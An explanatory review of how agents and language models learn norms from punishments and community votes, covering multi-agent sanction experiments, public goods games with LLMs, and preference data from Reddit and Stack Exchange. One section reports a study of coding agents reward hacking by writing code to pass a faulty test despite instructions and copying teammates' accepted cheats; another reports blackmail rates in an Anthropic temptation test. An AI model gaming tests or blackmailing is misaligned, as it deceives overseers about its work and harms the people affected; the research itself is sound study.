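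A total of downvotes therefore omits who objected and what they stood to gain, which an observer needs to know for this kind of inference. A designer could estimate each voter's habits without names, using a record of past votes under a permanent code. But the estimates in the table also require some acts that the designer already knows to be wrong or innocent, and votes alone cannot identify those. *Pref-GUIDE* trains a separate reward model for each person and combines the models into consensus labels. This reduces the effect of individual quirks but would not remove a bias that most of the raters share.

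### Penalties with written reasons

A written reason could give a model some of the information that a numerical score leaves out. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model attempts a task, receives a score and a written critique, and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the second but hardly improved the first. The model had learned to use criticism when it received it, but had internalised little of it.

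Song and colleagues tested two ways to improve a model's first attempts. One trains the model to produce the corrected answer on its first attempt, and weights each revised answer by its score minus the average score of the first attempts. If one first attempt in four is right, a correct revision gets a weight of +0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25. The other trains the model to predict the critique. Both improved first attempts more than the standard methods did on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

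In the method that learns from revisions, the score still determines which answers the model learns to give, and the critique only helps it find them. If the score came from a group that punishes harmless eccentricity, good critiques would help the model become conventional faster.

Reasons are more useful when the sanctions are sound but a learner might draw the wrong lesson from them. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trained models on examples in which a misleading cue appeared with the correct label, much as rarity appeared with harm in the example of the thousand acts. Models that also learned from the reasons behind the labels did best on all three datasets.

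Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training its Claude models on examples of good behaviour was often insufficient, and that teaching them to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective. Clauday's summary of the research, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, reports results from a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and training on the same responses with their ethical reasoning included lowered it to 3%.

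In another experiment, Anthropic first trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for liking certain cheeses, affordability for one model and American values for the other. It then trained both on the same cheese preferences, and each model generalised them according to the reasons in its documents. Reasons can thus determine which lesson a model learns when several fit the training data equally well. Both experiments, however, used examples of desired behaviour rather than penalties, and the reasons came from the developer. In a real group, they would come from the people doing the punishing.

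Some of those people would be candid. The student who told Parks and Stone that a generous member "makes us all look bad" gave a designer good reason to ignore the complaint. A rival has more reason to claim that somebody was hurt. Suppose the disinterested member in the table adds "this hurt someone" to 90% of penalties for wrong acts and 10% of penalties for innocent ones. The note raises the observer's belief that the act was wrong from 67% to 95%. If the rival adds it to 90% of penalties whether or not it is true, the belief stays at 28%.

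## Artificial agents that learn norms from one another's punishments

In the experiments described so far, people did the punishing. When artificial agents punish one another, each has to learn both how to avoid punishment and whom to punish. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes the Classifier Norm Model, a design from the AI laboratory DeepMind in which agents learn both from a public record of everyone's sanctions. The agents get no list of forbidden acts, so any norm that appears has to come from the sanctions.

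### How the Classifier Norm Model works

The agents move around a two-dimensional game and can zap one another with a short-range beam. One zap freezes the target for 25 time steps and marks it. A target that is zapped again while marked loses 10 points and is removed for another 25 steps.

Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the game records who could have punished whom, what the potential punisher saw just beforehand (*c*), and whether it fired (*z* = 1) or not (*z* = 0). Every agent can read the whole record. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a database of drivers honking at each other, in which each moment that a driver could honk at another but doesn't counts as approval.

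Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network separate from the one that chooses its actions. The classifier looks at a scene and outputs Ψ(*c*), its estimate of the probability that the group would disapprove. Training adjusts it to reduce the loss

L = −(1/*M*) × Σ [*z* × log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) × log(1 − Ψ(*c*))],

where *M* is the number of entries. If a zap followed, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. The classifier receives no information about who gained or lost from an act. A transgression is simply whatever resembles behaviour that agents have zapped before.

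The last component gives agents a motive to punish as the group does. An agent receives a bonus, α, for zapping when Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5 and a penalty, β, for zapping when it is lower. The penalty was twice the bonus in the main experiments. An agent that doesn't zap receives neither. Boyd and Richerson's theory has to explain why anyone would punish at a loss to themselves, but here the designers supply the reason. In one of their two games the bonus was large, worth as much as eating an apple.

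The way the classifier is trained makes it easy for a norm to start by accident. Each batch contained 32 zaps and 1,024 decisions not to zap, and the two sets carried equal weight. Suppose agents zap at 2% of opportunities overall, but at 4% when the other agent is green. The classifier would then give green agents a score of about 0.67, even though other agents leave them alone 96% of the time. Agents would then earn a bonus for zapping green agents, so they would do it more often. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect of this kind, in which weak patterns in early, mostly random behaviour grow into norms.

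### Planting berries and cleaning up pollution

In the first game, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any site in another colour. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster each plant of that colour produces berries, so a field of one colour yields three times as many berries as an even mix. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry, and the other half get 2 for a green one. Each agent gets 1 point for a berry of any other colour. To get the most berries, the group has to settle on one colour, but each agent would do best to eat while others plant.

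The second game has two kinds of pollution. Agents eat apples, which grow faster the more the two pollution levels differ, so cleaning both kinds equally is no better than cleaning neither. Again, the group has to settle on one kind of work and get enough members to do it.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and turns grey if it only eats. A grey agent is usually a free rider, and the classifier can detect the colour from a single frame.

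Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with agents that had the same learning algorithm but no bonus or penalty. They ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. With the Classifier Norm Model, the most common berry covered more than half the field on average, and groups in the pollution game concentrated on one kind of pollution. These groups also earned more reward than the comparison groups in both games, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment.

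The improvement came from agents choosing different targets rather than zapping less. They zapped each other about as often as before in the berry game and more often in the pollution game. In the berry game, they became more likely to zap free riders and agents that planted the second most common colour than agents that planted the dominant one. Learning from a public record of sanctions also helped. When agents in the pollution game learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves, their groups did better than groups without the model but worse than groups with access to every sanction.

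In an earlier version of the game, agents also learned to avoid looking like free riders. Once one colour covered the field, there was little left to replant, so an agent that stopped to eat turned grey and risked being zapped. Agents avoided this by rapidly recolouring berries to keep their own colour, which was pointless work that looked like a contribution. Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the rules so that agents in a uniform field seldom turn grey.

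### Blue berries and forgotten rules

Some groups settled on blue berries. No agent earns more from blue than from red or green, and switching to red would double what half the agents earn per berry without lowering what the others earn. But if agents happened to plant blue early in training and zapped those who didn't, their classifiers learned to approve of blue, and the bonuses kept that norm in place.

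A simple calculation shows why a dislike of harm would not necessarily free such a group. Suppose a share *r* of the field is red, the rest is blue, and everyone eats an equal share of both. A blue berry is worth 1 point to the average agent and a red one 1.5, so the group's income is proportional to

(1 − *r*)² + 1.5 × *r*².

This is 1 when the whole field is blue and 1.5 when it is all red. In between, it falls as low as 0.6, and it does not return to 1 until four fifths of the field is red. The first agents to plant red would therefore make the group poorer. Punishing them tracks both deviance and immediate harm, but it keeps the group from reaching the better, all-red field. A designer would have to compare whole fields to discover the mistake.

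The record also includes both norm enforcement and self-interested zapping. Agents sometimes zap a neighbour just to get a berry they are both after, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier may learn this simple pattern first.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifier from learning after a fixed number of steps for the norms to last. In the pollution game, ten groups whose classifiers kept learning earned a lot early on, but their returns then collapsed. The researchers offer two possible explanations but could not determine which was right.

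One possible explanation is that agents gave up free riding faster than they gave up stray zaps. Once nearly everybody cleans, random zaps mostly hit cleaners, and the classifier may come to mark them as punishable. This is plausible because zaps and non-zaps are weighted equally. If everyone in sight is a cleaner, cleaners make up the same share of zaps as of non-zaps, so the classifier's best estimate for them is 0.5, the level at which a zap starts to earn a bonus.

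The classifier may instead have forgotten that free riding is punished. Once free riding disappears, the classifier gets no new examples of agents punishing it, and neural networks can forget what they are no longer trained on. Free riding could then return unpunished. Either problem could affect any system that keeps learning from the sanctions of a well-behaved group, because successful sanctions stop the behaviour that provides examples to learn from. Freezing the classifier avoids both problems, but it also preserves whatever the group happened to be punishing at the time, including a failure to plant blue.

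### The case for silly rules

The blue norm was wasteful, but many human rules are merely arbitrary. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else and silly if it does not. They stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men keep their arrows warm in smoke, use only dark feathers and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season they took 402 arrows and used 9. One man made much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mocked him, and he did not socialise with the rest of the village.

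Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people find out whether their group still enforces its rules. In their simulation, members of a 100-agent group meet in pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. If an important rule applies, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher, an agent that punishes violations, and loses 1 point when it isn't. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. If a silly rule applies, the victim has nothing at stake but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher.

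In the main test, 60% of members were punishers. The members' best guess was also 60%, but it rested on so little evidence that meeting one non-punisher would lower it to 40%. The same meeting would lower the guess only to 59% among members with a long shared history. Silly rules gave the less certain members more evidence without exposing them to losses. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules and punishers gave up little to show their willingness to punish, about 75% of groups survived 250 periods, with 50 members on average. When silly rules were less common, the groups that survived lost most of their members before stabilising.

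Silly rules also helped members leave groups that were no longer worth belonging to. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. But if members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them were more likely to shrink or collapse.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports a different benefit. Groups of eight agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began to receive only 1 point for each further berry. The delay made the cause hard to detect, and agents without any rules never learned to avoid the poison.

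In a second version, the poisonous berry was taboo. Any agent that ate one acquired a mark that only the others could see. When a marked agent was zapped, it lost 35 points and the zapper gained 15, but an agent lost 20 points for zapping an unmarked one. These agents did learn to avoid the poison, and they eventually earned more as a group than agents without rules, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment.

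A third version added an identical taboo on a harmless berry, and these groups earned the most for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages and found an advantage over the single taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They attribute the advantage to extra practice at punishing, because a second taboo leads to more offences early on. An agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately, but it can chase and hit an offender in the same way whichever taboo the offender broke. The practice therefore makes punishment quicker and more reliable for both taboos, which makes both easier to learn.

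Groups that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 under one taboo and −0.39 under two, but the latter is not statistically reliable with 15 groups. The experimenters chose the taboos and rewarded the punishers, so the result shows that a harmless rule can speed up learning where punishing is already rewarded, but not that a group would invent such a rule or keep it for this reason.

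Köster and colleagues then tested what the agents had learned by placing each one alone in an empty room with a single berry. Agents from the groups with taboos avoided the poisonous berry. Those from groups with two taboos also avoided the harmless one, although nobody was there to punish them. These agents had internalised both rules, and their avoidance of the harmless berry shows that they had learned to avoid whatever colours the group punished rather than to avoid harm.

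Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI treating every enforced rule as equally important will do well in ordinary circumstances, when it can obey them all. When it can't, it will compromise equally on all of them. A robot that has learned a dress code and a ban on blocking fire exits from the same kind of rebuke would have no reason to sacrifice the dress code first.

### Language models as newcomers

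The agents in these games started from random behaviour, whereas language models have already learned many human norms from their training text. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn norms that were not in that text, using arbitrary invented ones such as replacing "because" with "brimble". A small model, Gemma-3 4B, joined a debate with two GPT-5-nano agents that enforced the rule. If Gemma broke it, the other two answered "No response." and withheld their reasoning, which made Gemma less likely to solve the problem.

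The newcomer could not learn such rules from a memory of the last ten debates alone, even with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. It did considerably better with an extra component that inferred the rule from examples and edited its answers, but success varied a lot with the type of rule and the model the component used.

The newcomer also picked up habits that nobody enforced. In one test, the real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the component's description of the rule also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which the other agents happened to use. Components designed to attend to the refusals copied fewer of these habits, but the copying continued even when Wynn and colleagues explicitly penalised it. The newcomer was treating a descriptive norm as an injunctive one. Such copying would do little damage in a group with mostly good habits, but it would also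 spread a harmful habit that the group tolerated.

### How language models punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same language model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. It then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute, and the experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, and could spend each one to give another member one token or take three away.

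The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about as much as people did in the experiment on which the study was based (18.3). DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o contributed about 14. The models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less, especially OpenAI's o1 series. The o1-mini model averaged 5.4 tokens, and 69% of its contributions were five tokens or fewer. For o1-preview, which played only one game, the figures were 9.2 tokens and 51%. In their written explanations, agents whose contributions fell over time cited maximising their own payoff more often, while cooperative agents more often mentioned the group.

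The title somewhat overstates the result, because o3-mini, another reasoning model, behaved differently depending on its settings. With medium reasoning effort, it contributed about 11 tokens and always gave more than five. The experiment tested only one size and two generations of some of these models, so it cannot establish that reasoning itself causes free riding.

All the models rewarded more often than they punished. People in the template experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while the models' ratios ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini with high reasoning effort. Rewards are less wasteful in this game because each one moves a token from one member to another, while each punishment destroys four tokens. The ratio does not show which acts the agents punished.

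Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June, does measure whom the agents punished. Teo simulated the sixteen-city game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models. The second column of the table gives the change in punishment received for each extra token contributed, so a positive number means agents punished generous members more. The third column applies these figures to the reward-maximising learner from the discussion of the sixteen cities, which loses 0.6 tokens for each token it contributes and 3 for each deduction point it receives. This calculation assumes that the figures in the second column count points from the whole group.

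| Size of model (billions of parameters) | Extra punishment per token contributed | Learner's gain from contributing one more token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.07 | −0.81 |
| 1.5 | +0.62 | −2.46 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.54 | −2.22 |
| 14 | +0.41 | −1.83 |
| 32 | −0.25 | +0.15 |

Only the largest model's sanctions would be enough to teach such a learner to contribute, and only barely. Sanctions from the 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions would make contributing even less attractive than it is without punishment.

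Retaliation does not explain this antisocial punishment. The punishment an agent received in one round was barely correlated with the punishment it handed out in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12 at every model size). The 1.5 and 14 billion parameter versions also targeted high contributors in the first round, before any agent had punished them. The 7 billion version targeted low contributors in the first round and high contributors only later.

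Teo treats the targeting as a secondary observation that needs replication. The slopes changed direction with model size and, by Teo's account, shifted substantially depending on whether the sanction was called "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points". The draft also states that wording does not explain the targeting, but for the four wordings it reports contributions, not who was punished. The software also counted any answer it could not read as zero punishment.

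If the sensitivity to wording is real, it would be a serious problem for anyone using such models as cheap substitutes for human judges. The sanction had the same price and effect under all four names, so a developer could change what a learner is punished for by renaming the penalty.

### When rejecting a cheat does not stop it

A sanction can also affect agents that only read about it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in much newer models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. The November study covers 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, each a separate working session.

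Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests could be passed only with a wrong answer. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Some cheated anyway by writing code that produced the wrong answer for that test. This is reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

When they worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' submissions and see whether the system had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

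The labels in most of the experiments came from the faulty tests, so the system sanctioned every correct solution and accepted cheats. In one experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even without a cheat to copy.

Vaid then tried several ways of correcting the signal. The table combines different experiments, so small differences between its rows mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share who cheated |
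|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |
| A cheat without a label | 64% |
| A cheat without a label, and a warning from an honest teammate | 21% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat went on to cheat too. Rejection did reduce copying, since agents copied the identical cheat much more often when it was labeled as accepted by the system. But it offered far less protection than one would expect from such an accurate reviewer.

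Vaid considers two reasons for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. In support of this, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that read no such sentence and saw an empty team record. A cheat also shows other agents a method, and in these tasks it was the only method that passed the test. Rejecting the cheat can withdraw the permission, but other agents can still see the method. A fine in a public goods game doesn't reveal a new method, because all the players already know how to keep their money.

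These models' weights stayed fixed, so none of them learned through training. The effect lasted mainly as long as the conversation did. When agents were given a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, against 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The agents had internalised little, although Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats entered a model's training data.

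The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cautions against a general ranking of models, because another study found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and the team has received any warnings from honest agents. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would be an obvious next step, since it would remove both the method of cheating and the permission to cheat, but Vaid leaves testing this to future research.

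## Language models trained on what online communities accept

The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study learned from a public record of who had zapped whom. Online communities keep similar records of upvotes, downvotes and deletions, and AI developers have been training language models on these records for several years.

### Votes as training data

For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic turned such records into pairs of texts, one better and one worse. They made 5.8 million pairs from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 1.4 million from Wikipedia and 1.1 million from the discussion site Reddit. On Reddit, the comment with more upvotes counted as better. On Stack Exchange, an answer scored log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus one if the person who asked the question accepted it. Every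 answer with a negative vote total scored −1, however low the total.

The Wikipedia pairs came closest to tracking harm. Each pair consisted of a section before and after an editor removed "suspected vandalism", which included misleading edits but also merely irrelevant ones. For Reddit, the researchers picked the communities they believed had the best data, so the signal depended on their judgement as well as on users' votes.

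Models trained first on these pairs needed fewer examples to learn later tasks, including judging summaries and moral scenarios. When the researchers reduced each ranking to separate labels of good and bad, accuracy rose further, by about 5 percentage points after 500 more pairs and 2 points after 5,000. The researchers suspect that a model trained on one community's ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently.

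The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so the dataset's creators used only pairs in which the newer comment had the higher score. Both comments needed at least one upvote. The losing comment is therefore usually an acceptable answer that fewer people liked, and the dataset contains little that a community would punish. Its creators say that the labels reflect helpfulness and that it is not intended for minimising harm.

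### Scoring a reply by how crowded its surroundings are

Many communities have nothing like the Stanford dataset. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes a method that uses only replies a community has accepted, without comparisons between them. Asking members to compare replies takes time and money, and in a support group for people with eating disorders it could also cause distress. Outsiders could make the comparisons instead, but they might misunderstand the group's norms.

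The method starts with a sentence encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so every reply becomes a point in a space where similar replies lie close together. Given a new conversation, the program finds the most similar past conversations (150 in the main tests) and collects the replies to them. It then scores a candidate reply by how crowded the region around it is:

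score = log[(1/*n*) × Σ exp(−*d*ⱼ² / 2σ²)],

where *n* is the number of collected replies, *d*ⱼ is the distance from the candidate to reply *j*, and σ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. A candidate with many close neighbours gets a high score.

The higher-scoring of two candidate replies becomes the "preferred" reply and the other the "rejected" one. Direct preference optimization, a standard procedure, then adjusts the language model to make preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones, without using a separate reward model.

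This method directly rewards typical replies. Votes and moderators affect which replies enter the collection, but a reply with 500 upvotes then counts no more than one with five. In the tests on Reddit data, votes did not affect which replies entered, because Gerard and Volkova put both the winning and losing comments from the Stanford training data into the collection. Density therefore measured only how usual a reply was.

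### How often voters prefer the typical reply

Gerard and Volkova checked how often the reply in the more crowded region was also the one Reddit users preferred. The table compares this with a supervised model trained on the votes. The last column shows density's improvement over guessing (50%) as a share of the supervised model's improvement.

| Reddit community | Density | Supervised model | Share of improvement |
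|---|---|---|---|
| askhistorians | 72% | 74% | 92% |
| askhr | 71% | 75% | 84% |
| asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% | 68% |
| asksocialscience | 64% | 80% | 47% |
| changemyview | 61% | 68% | 61% |
| askbaking | 60% | 65% | 67% |
| askculinary | 57% | 72% | 32% |

Density did almost as well as the supervised model in askhistorians, where moderators expect answers to cite sources, although that result comes from only 164 test pairs. In askculinary, it was not much better than guessing. Accuracy fell to between 49% and 68% when the program compared a reply with a random sample from the whole community instead of with similar conversations.

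Voters preferred the less typical reply in 28% to 43% of the pairs, so they were not simply punishing deviance. A model trained on density would learn the wrong preference in all of those cases.

Density was more accurate when the votes were more lopsided (a correlation of 0.48 across communities). Gerard and Volkova take this as evidence that density captures real community judgements rather than a fixed bias towards certain replies. However, the Stanford researchers point out that strong preferences are easier to predict in general. A crude preference for typical replies could produce the same pattern if voters tended to share it.

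### Eating-disorder forums and conflict groups

Gerard and Volkova then applied the method to four communities without ready-made comparisons. Three were eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums. The fourth was a set of groups on VKontakte, a Russian-language social network, that collect and discuss material about ongoing conflicts. Signs of acceptance varied by platform and included upvotes, replies, likes and reposts.

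Three commercial language models compared the density-trained model's replies with those of three other models: an ordinary instruction-following model, one given a few example community posts in its prompt, and one fine-tuned (trained further) to imitate the community's posts. They judged two replies at a time and chose the better one. The table shows how often they chose the density-trained model's reply.

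| Community | Against the ordinary model | Against examples in the prompt | Against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict groups, VKontakte | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The paper gives two figures for the comparison with fine-tuning on the Reddit data, 58.8% in the text and 53.8% in the results table. The table above uses 53.8%, which has a margin of error of 3.1 points, so it is only just distinguishable from an even split. The advantage over fine-tuning is small everywhere, which suggests most of the improvement over the ordinary model comes from learning to write like the community.

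The judges scored replies on relevance, or how well a reply fitted the conversation, and authenticity, or how well it matched the group's usual tone. On a sample of 200 examples, they agreed with the majority of three human experts 78% of the time. But the experts used the same two criteria, so nobody measured whether the replies were good for their readers. A reply that encouraged someone to skip meals could score well on both criteria in a group where members often did so.

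### A dangerous custom and a harmless oddity

Suppose that when someone on a home-repair forum asks how to replace a socket, eight of ten replies advise leaving the power on to save time, and two advise switching it off first. A newcomer then suggests switching off the power and marking each wire with a different colour of nail varnish, which is safe but new to the forum.

This example places the three kinds of reply on a line to keep the arithmetic simple. The dangerous advice is at 0, the usual careful advice is at 3, the nail varnish replies are at 6, and σ is 1. The table shows the density of each kind before taking the logarithm, first with the bad habit and then after moderators have deleted all the dangerous replies.

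| Reply | Density with the bad habit | Density after the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the power on | 0.802 | 0.011 |
| Switch the power off | 0.209 | 1.000 |
| Switch it off and use nail varnish | 0.002 | 0.011 |

With the bad habit, the method ranks the dangerous advice first and the harmless oddity last. It would do this even if the two careful replies had hundreds of upvotes each and the dangerous ones had only a few, as long as all ten were in the collection.

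Deleting the dangerous advice teaches the model to recommend switching off the power, but the model treats the nail varnish and the dangerous advice as equally bad. A region can be empty because moderators cleared it or because nobody has ever written anything there, and density cannot distinguish the two. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier did the opposite by default and counted agents that nobody zapped as approved.

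The method also has trouble when every candidate reply is unusual. In one of Gerard and Volkova's examples, a forum member suggests that semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, is not necessarily unsafe from pharmacies that mix their own version. The real reply warned that nobody could guarantee the safety of such a product. The method ranked an artificial reply that explained the keto diet above another that at least asked about the drug and the pharmacy. Both artificial replies were very different from anything the community had written, so the ranking was essentially arbitrary.

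Gerard and Volkova warn that the method reproduces whatever norms it finds, including harmful ones, and that any correction has to come from outside the signal. They also point out that the replies come from people who are still active. Members who only read, or who left because of how others treated them, contribute nothing, although a model trained this way could affect them too. If a group drives out everyone who objects to its customs, those customs will look more widely accepted than before.

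Coordinated groups could also manipulate the signal. Each score depends on a limited number of similar conversations, so a group might need to flood only the threads on one topic to change what a model learns about it. A model that posted in the forum could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If its replies joined the collection, they would make the crowded regions more crowded, much as early random zaps grew into norms among Vinitsky and colleagues' agents.

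For these reasons, Gerard and Volkova advise against using the method across a whole platform. They would treat it as "an analytical instrument rather than a deployment-ready alignment strategy" unless the community consents and has ways to complain. They recommend consulting the people affected before using it in mental health forums. Learning from existing posts spares members the work of comparing replies, but it also makes it easy to train a model on their posts without asking them.

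### Can a model predict what a community values?

A developer might try to skip the training and ask a capable language model what a community would approve of. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VASTU*, using 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities for gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Half the comments scored in their community's top 5%, and the other half scored below the 70th percentile.

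The researchers measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen comment from the top group above one from the lower group. Guessing would score 0.5. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62, and only when it could see a description of the community and the comment being answered. Small language models trained on the task reached 0.64 to 0.71. Text classifiers trained separately for each community did best, at 0.74.

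With a simple prompt, the language models missed over 80% of the comments that communities had valued. The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. It asked whether a comment would be in the top 5%, but half of the test comments were, so a model that took the question literally would answer no most of the time. The prompted models were also from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

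Goyal and colleagues reviewed 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, casual swearing and references that only members would understand. It seemed to favour longer, more polite comments. The rejected comments were mostly harmless but would score poorly under a general standard of good behaviour, so learning from the community can correct real errors. But the benchmark counts every disagreement with the votes as an error, so a model would also lose points for rejecting a cruel joke that the community had upvoted.

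Communities did not reliably prefer less hostile comments. Using an automatic detector to rank comments from least to most toxic predicted approval slightly worse than guessing (0.45). Supportive and polite language was the strongest sign of approval in advice communities, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics. A reward model trained on gaming votes might therefore teach a chatbot to be less supportive. These results do not show that members of those communities enjoy harm, because toxicity detectors can react to swear words that hurt nobody, and a comment can be polite without being useful.

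Communities also express approval in ways other than votes, such as citations in science. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year, in which one paper had significantly more citations, and trained models to pick that paper. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time. GPT-5.4, a newer and stronger model than those in *VASTU*, scored 81.6% without this training. Prompting may therefore work better than Goyal and colleagues found, at least for communities whose publications are as well documented as scientists' are.

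Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. The model proposed several ideas at a time, and each was rewarded according to the share of the others that it beat in the judge's assessment. Citations contain even less information about disapproval than votes do. A paper may have few citations because it is wrong, unfashionable or little read, and a model rewarded this way would learn to avoid all three.

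### Votes that follow earlier votes

All these methods treat approval as information about the text, but voters also respond to one another. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), tested this on a news site by randomly changing the initial ratings of comments. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that they needed an experiment because a comment with a high early score may later do well simply by being good.

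The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. A comment that began with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to get a positive rating from the next viewer, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair rating cancelled these out. Herding, the tendency to follow earlier ratings, appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics, IT or general news.

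At least part of the increase came from a change of opinion, because the same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes after seeing a positive rating. Taylor reports little evidence that any of it came from attracting a different kind of voter.

On Reddit, downvotes did more damage. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) studied 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They used a program to cast random votes on about two-thirds of them and left the rest alone for comparison.

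| Artificial vote | Change in final score, posts | Change in final score, comments |
|---|---|---|
| One upvote | +11.02% | No reliable increase in the average |
| One downvote | −5.15% | −37.4% |

Layout probably explains much of the difference between the two sites. The site in the 2013 experiment showed comments in order of age, whereas Reddit ranks them by votes and initially shows only the top 200. One early downvote can push a comment out of view, so nobody sees it to counter the downvote. Glenski and Weninger did not record where each comment appeared on the page, so they could not test this explanation directly. A few extremely popular comments can also skew the averages, but the harm from downvotes remained when the researchers removed the top 1%.

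A training procedure would treat a comment's low score the same way whether it came from many independent readers or from one early downvote. If early votes were random, as in these experiments, the errors would mostly average out over millions of comments, and training would only need more data. But real early votes are not random, and if the people who vote first tend to dislike newcomers or defend their friends, herding would strengthen the same bias in thread after thread. The rival in the earlier example, who penalises most innocent acts, would have far more influence by voting first.

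Herding can also last. *When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey, 2018) compared beers whose first rating was high on one website and low on another. The gap between their ratings on the two sites was still noticeable after 20 or more ratings. The Stanford researchers mention herding as a limitation of their dataset. Requiring the preferred comment to be the newer one corrects for its shorter time on the page, but not for votes that follow other votes.

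People can add little information even when they are not simply following the majority. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, studied 198,275 votes from 4,003 elections of Wikipedia administrators, where voters could add a short explanation. Later voters gave less evidence and more often wrote something like "per above". They did not do this more often when one side was far ahead. Once the researchers accounted for how much others had already written, a voter's place in the order no longer mattered, which suggests late voters thought there was little left to add.

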